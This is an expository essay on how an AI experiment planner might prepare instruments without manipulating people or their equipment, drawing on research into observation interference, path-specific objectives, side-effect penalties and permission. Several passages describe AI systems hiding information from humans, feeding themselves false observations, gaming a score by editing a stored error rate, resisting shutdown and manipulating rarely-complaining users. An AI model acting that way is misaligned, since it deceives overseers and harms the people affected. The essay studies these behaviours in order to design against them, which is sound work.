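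The test should therefore flag a step only when a strictly better alternative was available with the same resources, and refer pairs it can't rank to people. Later experiments don't usually justify garbling the results of an earlier one. Blackwell also proved that if adding noise to one experiment's results can reproduce another experiment, this remains true after the lab combines each with the same independent experiment.

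### An assistant that hides things to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planner can sometimes be right to give people less information than it could. In the paper's model, a human and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what that is, and neither can see everything. An action is observation-interfering if another available action has the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but gives the human strictly more information in the Blackwell sense, whatever the human does. Reversing one verdict in five is observation-interfering, because the planner could have passed them all on unchanged.

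Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that sees nothing the human can't never needs to interfere with what the human observes. In their example, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off. The installation fails half the time, and running an experiment after a failed installation does more harm than running it after a successful one does good. The best assistant turns logging back on, so that the human sees any error message before deciding whether to run the experiment.

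The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program, some of which are unavailable or won't work with the rest of the machine's software. The assistant can see which ones are compatible, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list of available versions. It should remove the incompatible ones, so the person can choose any remaining version. In some games like this one, every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere.

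If the assistant could tell the person which versions work, it would not need to remove any. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant can communicate with the person freely and without limit, there is always an optimal solution in which it does not interfere. They still expect the problem to arise in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

Each removal hides an entry, but a person who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. The proof replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one and lets the human add back any noise, as in the easy half of Blackwell's theorem.

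The policy-level definition also covers omissions. If an assistant knows that a door is locked and could show this by trying the handle, not trying it counts as interference when the attempt would have no other effect. A planner that knows a sensor is broken and stops using it without saying so may be hiding the fault from the lab, even though it has deleted no data.

An assistant has further incentives to interfere when the person it is helping doesn't play optimally. In one example, a person choosing between two computers cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors and only slightly about the brand of its ordinary processor. If both computers have ordinary processors, the choice reveals only the slight preference. An assistant that will later choose machines for this person can learn more by making one of them look like a graphics machine. The incentive disappears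 if the person is willing to use choices as a code, or if the two can communicate freely, which a lab would presumably prefer to being tricked.

The third incentive arises when people make mistakes, and it can exist even if neither side has private information. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person is more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value is larger, following a standard formula, Boltzmann rationality. With the formula's consistency parameter set to 1, the summary leads to an average value of 3.93 and the full page to 3.86. A person reading the summary expects a difference of 4 and rarely chooses the worse setting, while a person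 reading the full page often chooses it when the difference is only 1.

### How much hiding pays

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation to study how these incentives trade off. A human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some products. The assistant can hide up to four products, and the human then chooses from the rest, tending to favour those with a higher visible attribute. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

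With two private observations, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as possible when the human chose almost at random. When the human was more consistent, hiding too many products destroyed useful information. An assistant with no private observations lost value with every product it hid, and the incentive to hide grew as it gained more observations. The extreme cases can be calculated exactly from the setup:

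| Products hidden | Human chooses at random, assistant sees two attributes | Human always chooses the best visible attribute, assistant sees two | Same human, assistant sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 | 1.300 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 | 1.167 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 | 1.000 |

For the consistent human, hiding one product adds only 0.019. An assistant that wrongly thinks this human chooses at random will hide four products and reduce the average value from 1.333 to 1.208. Whether hiding products helps therefore depends on whether the assistant has judged the human correctly. These numbers come from a model of human choice rather than from experiments with people, so they illustrate the incentives but don't show how often a laboratory should hide anything.

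Emmons and colleagues point out that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, because interference makes the human less certain but not systematically wrong. For example, a lab that knows the planner reverses one verdict in five will be 77% sure after each verdict and right 77% of the time. Its average belief stays at 0.5, so the expected-posterior test misses the interference, and so does a calibration check. The lab can detect the loss only by comparing the noisy verdicts with the originals.

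The definition of an interfering action compares only actions with identical effects and rewards, so deleting an image to save a trivial amount of storage may not count as interfering. An auditor should also compare the planner's action with alternatives that are almost identical, and ask whether the saving was worth the lost information.

### When a planner controls its own inputs

A planner that controls an instrument can also alter the data before reading them itself. If its score is the true information it gains about a fixed θ, it has nothing to gain from doing so. Suppose Y is the original data and Z is anything the planner computes from Y without taking another measurement. The data-processing inequality says that

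I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; Y)

This is the same fact about garbling, expressed in bits. If the planner replaces every reading with "clean", Z is the same whatever the culture's state, so the planner learns nothing about the culture from Z.

The same point applies to agents with very general abilities that have a delusion box, which lets them rewrite their own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare four agents that value different things. If the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5 out of a possible 1 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself observations that count as achieving its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

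The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Observations it wrote itself fit every world that contains a delusion box, so they can't rule any of those worlds out. To learn more, the agent has to let real observations through, so it will not consistently use the box. Ring and Orseau argue this, without a full proof, for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained more simply that an agent can't add new knowledge to the world because it already knows what it would add.

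Ring and Orseau designed this early agent for worlds without randomness, and Orseau acknowledged that in a random world it might watch noise forever, like the agents beside the noisy tile in *AIXIjs*. An identity shows how seeking entropy differs from seeking information:

H(Y) = I(θ; Y) + H(Y | θ)

The entropy of an observation includes both the information it gives about θ and the noise that would remain if θ were known. At even odds, the plate reader reads "clean" half the time whether its error is 0.30 or 0.05, so each reading has one bit of entropy either way. A planner that seeks entropy would therefore have no reason to calibrate the reader.

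A trap where every observation is the same would suit an agent that aims only to predict well. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent that seeks information gain instead, and showed that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

The reassurance fails if the score is a flawed estimate of the information gained. Suppose the reader's error rate is stored in a file that the planner can edit. Changing it from 0.30 to 0.05 raises the calculated gain from 0.119 bits to 0.714, although the readings are no more accurate. A planner that evaluated the edit in advance with an accurate model would give it no credit. But one trained by trial and error on the calculated score would be rewarded for the edit and could learn to make it.

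Random errors in the estimate are a problem even if the planner can't edit anything. Suppose 100 possible steps are each worth 0.1 bits, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. If the planner picks the step with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.23 bits on average, more than twice the step's real value. This exaggeration grows as the planner searches more steps, and some of the errors may be easy to exploit repeatedly. The lab can limit the problem by recalculating the chosen step's gain with a separate estimator that the planner had no access to during the search.

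The data-processing inequality does not protect anyone else either, because a planner can keep the original readings and pass on the noisy ones, losing no information itself. It might do this to keep the lab from stopping the campaign, since *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant that shares a rational person's goals may avoid shutdown when each has information the other lacks.

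### Blinding an assessor

Blinding means withholding information from someone because it might distort their judgement. Suppose a lab tests a disinfectant by treating half of 200 cultures, chosen at random, and asks an assessor to judge by eye which ones are contaminated. The planner could label each culture "treated" or "untreated". Leaving off the labels gives the assessor less information without changing the cultures, so blinding is observation-interfering under Emmons and colleagues' definition.

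Visible labels can still bias the results. Suppose the disinfectant is useless, and 30% of each group is contaminated. A blinded assessor who is wrong about 5% of the plates will call 32% of both groups contaminated, which correctly suggests no effect. An assessor who sees the labels and expects the disinfectant to work may be lenient with treated plates, missing 20% of the contaminated ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the clean ones. The same assessor may be strict with untreated plates, missing 2% of the contaminated ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. That assessor would call 25% of the treated plates and 36% of the untreated plates contaminated, and the lab would see a false benefit of 11 percentage points.

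This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that people make the best possible use of whatever they see. The labels would not harm an ideal assessor, but they could harm a real one, whose expectations may affect close calls.

It also matters who lacks the information, and for how long. The person who analyses the trial needs to know which cultures were treated and will get this from a list after the assessor has finished. This delay keeps the assessor's expectations from influencing the marks. If the planner deleted the list, the trial would be useless, so someone else should keep it. The lab should decide beforehand when to release the list and what would justify releasing it early.

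A planner could use the same argument to hide almost anything, by claiming that people would misjudge the data. The product simulation shows why a planner might do this, since an assistant that expects the human to choose badly has good reason to make the choice itself. The lab can test such a claim about its assessor by preparing plates whose state it already knows, showing them to the assessor with and without labels, and counting the errors. If the labels don't affect the number of errors, the lab has no reason to withhold them.

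Even if people make more mistakes with the full data, the planner can offer a summary and keep the complete record available. The person reading about the command could then have used the short page and still had access to the long one. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### Using up the only sample

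Some tests destroy the thing they measure. Suppose the lab has one small culture and two plans. A destructive assay would reveal with certainty whether the culture arrived contaminated, but would leave nothing behind. A reading with error 0.05 would be less reliable, but someone could later test the same culture for a resistance gene. Assume that each question is at even odds, that the two are unrelated, and that the later test would be perfect:

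| Plan | Information about contamination | Information still available about the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive assay | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Reading, keeping the culture | 0.714 bits | 1 bit |

The Blackwell order doesn't rank the two plans, because neither is a garbling of the other. Adding noise to the assay's result can't reveal anything about the gene, and the noisy reading can't reproduce a perfect answer about contamination. The assay is better for answering the declared question, but someone who needs to know about the gene would choose the reading.

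The bits for both questions add up to 1.714 for the reading and 1 for the assay, but these totals depend on which questions someone thought to include. Even with an agreed list, an experiment that gives more bits may be worse for a particular decision. In a second example from Rauh and colleagues, a system can be in state A, B or C. Two experiments give the same information, 0.311 bits, about whether it is in state C, and the second gives a further 0.344 bits about the rest of the state. But a person who wins one unit for a correct bet on B or C, and nothing if the state is A, wins 0.5 units on average with the first experiment and only 0.375 with the second. The extra information is mostly about A, which doesn't help with the bet.

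Sterilising the culture is easier to judge than the assay. It can destroy evidence of contamination before anyone has recorded it, and anything the lab could learn from the sterilised culture, it could also learn by leaving the culture alone and sterilising it later if necessary. If the lab's question is about the culture as it arrived, sterilising it is at best no help and usually loses information. Emmons and colleagues' definition of an interfering action doesn't cover this case, because leaving the culture alone has a different effect on the world. An auditor therefore has to compare what the lab could still learn under each plan, as well as what the planner reports.

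A planner scored only on the declared question has no reason to save the culture once the culture can't yield more information about that question. The planner would use up the culture to reduce the error of a final reading from 5.1% to 5.0%, a gain of about 0.004 bits. The lab could set a minimum gain that justifies destroying a sample, but the right minimum depends on how useful the sample might be to others.

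The lab can often avoid the choice by dividing the culture, freezing part of it, or running the tests that leave it intact before the one that destroys it. The destructive test may be unnecessary if the first reading is convincing enough for the decision at hand. If the sample is too small to divide and the test is still worth running, the planner should first tell the lab which other tests will become impossible and wait for a decision.

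## Deciding what may be changed to get better data

Switching off the neighbour's centrifuge passes every check so far. It does not change the question, and if the lab knows that the bench is now quiet, its average belief does not change either. The readings also become more informative in the Blackwell order, because randomly reversing about 28% of the quiet readings would reproduce the noisy ones.

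The plan is objectionable because it may have ruined the neighbour's samples and nobody asked the neighbour. A score based only on information cannot account for either problem, so deciding what the planner may change requires a different criterion.

### Taking away the reason to interfere

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses recommendation systems that can perform better by making their users' tastes more predictable. Few designers could write down which tastes a user ought to have, so the paper proposes removing any incentive for the system to influence them. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if that part is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

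A state can be subtle because nobody can rank its possible values ethically, or because designers don't trust themselves to describe the ranking. It can also be subtle because the agent might be able to disable whatever enforces the reward, or because the law might forbid rewarding the state, as with deliberate influence on a market price. Finally, designers may leave the matter to someone else, as a judge may have to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. This last reason fits the centrifuge best, because the neighbour decides when it runs and the lab doesn't know what is inside. The plate reader isn't subtle, because the lab wants it to make as few errors as possible and can easily say so.

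Removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. A centrifuge is fairly stable, because a planner with no incentive to affect it is unlikely to stop it by accident.

To find the incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A planner can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path leads from its action, through that variable, to its score:

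press switch → centrifuge stops → bench stops shaking → reading improves → score rises

The neighbour's samples are not on this path, because the centrifuge affects them but they don't affect the score. The planner therefore has no incentive to ruin them, but it may still do so by using the centrifuge. The centrifuge is the variable to list as delicate, because the planner uses it. Listing the samples instead would achieve nothing, though a designer might naturally do so because they are what the neighbour cares about.

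A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate variables had behaved as they would under some default action:

score(a) = E[ U(a, Z₀) ]

Here U is the ordinary score, a is the action being considered, and Z₀ stands for the values the delicate variables would have had under the default. Everything else responds to a as usual.

Suppose vibration causes the reader's errors, and the lab has two ways of reducing the error rate from 0.30 to 0.05. It can stop the centrifuge, or it can calibrate the reader to compensate for the shaking. By default, the centrifuge keeps running and the reader stays uncalibrated. With two time slots, the scores are:

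| Plan | Ordinary score | Centrifuge delicate | Centrifuge and reader delicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 0.219 bits | 0.219 bits | 0.219 bits |
| Calibrate, then read | 0.714 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Stop the centrifuge, then read | 0.714 bits | 0.119 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Stop the centrifuge in no time, then read twice | 0.880 bits | 0.219 bits | 0.219 bits |

With the centrifuge on the list, stopping it uses a slot without raising the score, so the planner calibrates instead. The planner uses these scores only to choose its actions, so if the centrifuge does stop, the lab should still interpret the reading with the true error of 0.05.

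The last row shows that the objective removes a reward without adding a penalty. If the lab couldn't calibrate, a planner that could stop the centrifuge without using any time would be indifferent between stopping it and leaving it running. Even a tiny penalty for pressing the switch would make the planner leave it running.

The method also leaves the planner free to use changes it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person has already fallen into the river. A planner could likewise use the quiet after the neighbour's run has finished.

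The same applies when the agent caused the change by mistake. In a version where the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. But a neighbour whose run the planner had accidentally ended might prefer it to restart the centrifuge.

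Calibration has the same kind of graph as stopping the centrifuge:

calibrate → reader compensates → reading improves → score rises

The arrows don't show that one route is acceptable and the other isn't. If a cautious designer lists the reader as delicate too, calibration becomes worthless, and the planner goes back to taking two noisy readings. So the list of delicate variables distinguishes preparation from interference, and the objective only enforces that distinction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

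### What would have happened otherwise

The objective needs an estimate of how the delicate variables would have behaved by default. The most principled way to get one is to simulate a policy that the designers trust. Two methods that take less work are to use a rule for how the variables usually change and to assume they would keep their present values.

If the neighbour's run will end by itself before the second slot, one noisy reading and one quiet reading would give 0.737 bits, slightly more than calibrating first. A planner that assumes the centrifuge will keep running expects only 0.219 bits from two readings, so it calibrates and loses 0.023 bits. The opposite mistake loses more information. A planner that wrongly assumes the bench will be quiet by default expects 0.880 bits from two readings, but gets only 0.219 because the centrifuge is running during both.

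The planner gains no reason to touch the switch in either case, because the assumed state of the centrifuge is the same whatever the planner does. Even a wrong estimate doesn't restore the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the planner's action, even indirectly.

Experiments also can't generally measure the quantity the objective needs, except for effects over a single time step. That quantity concerns a mixed history, in which the ordinary parts of the world respond to an action and the delicate parts behave as though the action never happened. For one reading, the lab can imitate this by keeping the centrifuge running. Over several weeks, though, the planner's requests might affect the neighbour's goodwill, which affects when the room is free, which affects later requests. No real sequence of weeks would include the requests without their effect on the neighbour. A simulator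 can calculate such a history, but the answer depends on how well it represents the neighbour.

### Learners that changed their own data

The path-specific objective is partly a response to a problem that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) described in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's incoming data that the system itself causes. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out when a learner would start to use the second method.

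In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Doing so adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error in the current round. The learner passes if it doesn't make this trade.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

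| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues told the agent to maximize its score in the current round only, so it passes the test by defecting.

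Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Many failed after the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but selection favoured those that had by chance made their future easier. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

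Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, could fail even without selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of the cooperation it recorded followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of the defection followed defection and earned −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting was better in every round.

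These results suggest that a lab may be wrong to rely on a greedy planner for safety. If the lab runs twenty versions of the planner and keeps copying those that finish with the most bits, it may select versions that disturb the neighbours, even though none of them looks ahead.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This brought failures close to the original level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders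 with more than 60% accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues accept such a shift if it agrees with the goal and object if it doesn't. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false by getting the drivers to brake, but a news service that should predict its readers' interests goes against its goal if it changes them. This rule correctly excludes sterilising the culture, which replaces the lab's question with a different one. It doesn't exclude stopping the centrifuge, which serves the lab's goal of finding out about the culture as well as calibration does.

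Farquhar and colleagues later ran the news simulation with path-specific objectives. They listed users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed as before. Interests still drifted, even under random recommendations, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations speed this up by showing people the same topics repeatedly. A planner could similarly disturb the neighbour without aiming to, by running a freezer that overloads the shared circuit and stops the centrifuge. It would get no credit for the quiet bench, but it would also have no reason to avoid the overload.

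More recent work has found the incentive in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from a population in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful answers. In therapy-style conversations, the models learned to recognise those users from context and behaved harmfully only with them. Averaging over all users could easily hide this, so an auditor of a laboratory planner should check separately how it treats the neighbours who rarely complain.

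Current terminology separates shifts by their cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a shift exogenous if it would happen without the model, as when a population ages, and endogenous if the model causes it, as when a hospital's triage system changes which patients arrive. This distinction helps to find out why a model has become less accurate, but it doesn't separate calibration from interference, because the planner causes both.

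### Means and side effects

Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as creating an agent that does not intend to use the delicate state. They take the idea of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), who define it in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that thing been going to turn out the same way anyway. Formally, an agent that does a intends to affect a set of variables O if some alternative a′ satisfies

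E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′), with O fixed at its value under a]

and no smaller set of variables would do. The alternatives come from a reference set, which often contains just a default action.

Suppose the planner stops the centrifuge and reads once, which gives 0.714 bits, instead of reading twice. If the centrifuge were going to stop anyway, reading twice would give more, 0.880 bits, so the planner intends to stop it. If the neighbour's samples were going to be ruined anyway but the bench kept shaking, reading twice would give less, only 0.219 bits, so the planner doesn't intend to ruin them. By the same calculation, a planner that calibrates the reader intends to change it.

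The definition reflects a distinction many people make in ethics. If someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it kills one, the death is a side effect. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the one person. People typically judge diverting the trolley less permissible in this variant, where hitting the one person is the means of saving the five.

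The verdict on intent depends on which variables the model contains. If the model of the looped track has separate variables for hitting the person and the person's death, the agent intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. A lab's choice of variables could change the verdict on its planner in the same way. If its model had a single variable for whether the neighbour's run is going properly, covering both the shaking and the condition of the samples, the planner would intend to spoil the run.

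*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrected a flaw in the earlier definition of intention, which could imply that an agent intended an outcome it couldn't influence. The paper also proved that intention has the same graphical condition as a control incentive, which is a path from the decision through the outcome to the score. Intention therefore can't provide the distinction missing from the graph.

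It does lead to a practical test, which is to guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance sent. A lab could run its planner in a simulation where the centrifuge is already off. If the planner no longer goes near the neighbour's bench, it was presumably going there to get the centrifuge switched off.

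The test can mislead when an agent's behaviour changes for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. A naive reading of the test is that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user.

Intention is also a poor test for manipulation because it covers the harmless change to the reader but not the damage to the samples. Some legal definitions extend intent to side effects that are almost certain. They would cover this damage if the planner knew about the samples, but in the original example its model doesn't contain them.

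### Penalties for changing too much

Another approach charges an agent for its effects on the world, whether or not it uses them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder an action makes it to reach other states. For every state s, let R(x; s) be how easily the agent could reach s from x. The penalty is the average over all states of

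max( R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0 )

so the agent pays for the options it removes and nothing for those it adds. A weight sets the penalty against the reward for the task. With a suitable weight, the agent walks around a vase that it could have smashed on a shortcut, but still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a related method, which gives the agent a set of unrelated goals and penalises any gain or loss in how well it could achieve them. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had listed. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so.

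Counting improvements creates a problem for calibration. Suppose the two extra goals are to finish the neighbour's run and to classify a different plate correctly:

| | Calibrate | Stop the centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing the neighbour's run | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Chance of classifying another plate correctly | rises from 0.70 to 0.95 | rises from 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Penalty for losses only | 0 | 1 |
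| Penalty for all changes | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Each penalty ranks the two steps correctly, which information gain could not do. But the second penalty also discourages useful preparation, and this effect grows with how widely useful the preparation is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This helps set the weight, but someone still has to decide what to count.

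The baseline against which the agent measures its effects also matters. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it may try to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own good work. For example, it may collect a reward for saving a vase, then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, provided the agent also simulates delayed effects. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), notes that the right baseline is often unclear and leaves the choice to future work.

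These penalties work only on what the agent can observe or model. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this makes them hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended surroundings. A planner that doesn't know about the samples would calculate no loss from stopping the centrifuge.

They also take no account of whose options disappear. Opening the lab's last single-use test kit removes options permanently, although the lab bought the kit to use it. Stopping a run that the neighbour can restart removes almost none, so a planner might accept the small penalty every day, and the neighbour would lose an hour each time. *Be Considerate* (2021) comes closer to the real objection by having an agent consider how its actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others. Such an agent would count the neighbour's lost hour and mostly disregard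 the lab's used kit.

### Asking the neighbour

The most direct criterion is permission. The lab may calibrate the plate reader because it owns or has booked it. The neighbour controls the centrifuge, so the planner needs the neighbour's agreement to stop it. This criterion distinguishes the two steps even if they have the same effect on the data and the planner knows nothing about the samples. It also explains why stopping the centrifuge becomes acceptable once the neighbour agrees.

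Asking about everything would be slow, and some of the people affected may be impossible to reach. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests instead basing decisions on what they would agree to. In ordinary cases, the AI follows simple rules, such as not touching other people's equipment. If conditions are unusual and the stakes are at least moderate, it simulates a negotiation among the people affected. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) treats such a negotiation as a structured exchange of objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf.

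In this case the negotiation would be short, because the neighbour objects to losing the samples and the lab has only a weak reason to stop the centrifuge. Stopping it would give the lab 0.166 bits more than calibrating if it takes no time, and nothing more if it takes a time slot. The lab's reason would be stronger if it couldn't calibrate, since a quiet bench would then be worth 0.661 bits, and stronger still if a patient's treatment depended on the result.

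But the planner could ask the neighbour, who is next door, and simulated agreement is a poor substitute for that. The planner would be negotiating on behalf of someone whose interests it may not know, and its own score would rise if it concluded that the neighbour would agree. Simulated agreement makes more sense in an emergency, or for minor matters where people have accepted a general rule in advance.

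Real permission can also be flawed. The neighbour may agree because the planner said that a pause would be harmless, so that statement needs the same checks for bias and omission as the planner's data. A building manager may have the authority to cut the power but not know that a run is in progress. Other people may also have a stake, such as the patients whose samples are in the centrifuge.

The planner should therefore leave the centrifuge running and calibrate the reader. If calibration isn't possible, it should ask the neighbour whether the centrifuge can be stopped, explain why, and accept a refusal. Permission also gives the designer a reason to list the centrifuge as delicate but not the reader, which the causal graph could not provide. A penalty for side effects is still useful, because the planner may be entitled to do something that harms a person nobody thought to ask.

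Experiments can test whether an AI agent respects permission. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) is a benchmark that places language-model agents in simulated workplaces, where policy documents set out the official procedure and logs or notes reveal a shortcut. Two of its variants permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one, which tests whether usefulness alone affects the agent's behaviour. For the plate reader, a lab would also want the reverse comparison, in which stopping the centrifuge is equally useful in both versions but the neighbour permits it in only one. A planner scored only on information would behave the same way in both.

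### Qualifying for a better sensor

Another version of Huan and Marzouk's contaminant search includes a step that is harder to judge by these criteria. The vehicle still takes two measurements, but it now carries a coarse sensor, with a noise variance of 4, and a precise one, with a noise variance of 0.25. The precise sensor is scarce, so the rules reserve it for cases with a good chance of locating the source. The variance of the vehicle's belief about the source's position starts at 4. The vehicle must use the precise sensor when this variance is below 3 and may not use it otherwise.

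With only the coarse sensor, the lookahead planner usually moves right at once, ahead of the wind-blown plume. With the precise sensor available, it first moves left, towards the source's likely position. This requires more travel, but a measurement there is more likely to bring the variance below 3. The planner gets the variance below 3 in about 55% of runs. A batch design, which can't plan around the first result, moves right and gets it below 3 in 8% of runs. The mean reward is 0.26 for the lookahead planner and 0.15 for the batch design. The lookahead planner's mean reward is 0.51 in the runs where the variance falls below 3 and −0.01 in the others.

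The planner arranged its first measurement around the rule, but it meets the condition by learning where the source is. If the belief stayed normally distributed, reducing its variance from 4 to 3 would require about 0.21 bits of information. Gaming the rule would mean lowering the recorded variance without learning that much, for instance by understating the coarse sensor's noise or discarding readings that left the variance too high. The earlier checks on the data would catch both.

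Looking for intention helps little, because the planner intends to qualify just as a student who studies intends to pass an exam. If a designer listed access to the precise sensor as delicate and held it at "coarse" by default, the planner would have no reason to qualify. It would presumably move right again, as it did when it had only the coarse sensor. That would discourage the planner from meeting the rule's requirement to narrow down the source early.

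Checking whether the planner had permission gives a clearer answer. The people who control the sensor published a condition for using it, and the planner met that condition honestly, so it followed the rule.

The sensor's owners might still be unhappy with the result. A variance of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.73, down from 2 at the start, so a vehicle can qualify while its estimate of the source's location is still rough. The lookahead planner also uses the precise sensor about seven times as often as the batch design, and its score includes no penalty for doing so. If the owners set the threshold expecting requests in 8% of campaigns, other teams could find the sensor unavailable. Before the campaign starts, the planner should therefore report how often it is likely to qualify, so that the owners can lower the threshold, charge for each use or set a quota.

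## Designing a planner that prepares without manipulating

A lab that wants its planner to calibrate the plate reader and leave the centrifuge running could review every step by hand. It could also build the planner to propose fewer bad steps. The main designs differ in who or what looks ahead to later experiments: the people who write the menu of experiments, the planner itself, a supervisor who approves each step, or a program built around an AI that only predicts.

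### Bundling preparation with measurement

The simplest design keeps greedy selection but changes the list of experiments. A technician enters "calibrate, then read" as a single experiment lasting two time slots. This bundle gains 0.714 bits, or 0.357 per slot, while an uncalibrated reading gains 0.119. A planner that picks the most bits per slot therefore calibrates, although it considers only the next item. With three slots, it follows the bundle with another calibrated reading and gets 0.880 bits, as much as the best lookahead plan. With only one slot, the bundle doesn't fit, and the planner correctly takes an uncalibrated reading.

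With bundles, the technician has to look ahead for the planner, and may not look far enough. Suppose the lab has 20 slots and 20 cultures to classify, each at even odds, and calibration takes six slots. A bundle that calibrates and then reads one culture gains 0.714 bits in seven slots, or 0.102 per slot. Reading a culture without calibrating gains 0.119 bits in one slot, so the planner reads all 20 that way and gains 2.4 bits. Calibrating once and reading 14 cultures would gain 10.0 bits, but the planner will do this only if somebody has written a bundle that follows one calibration with many readings.

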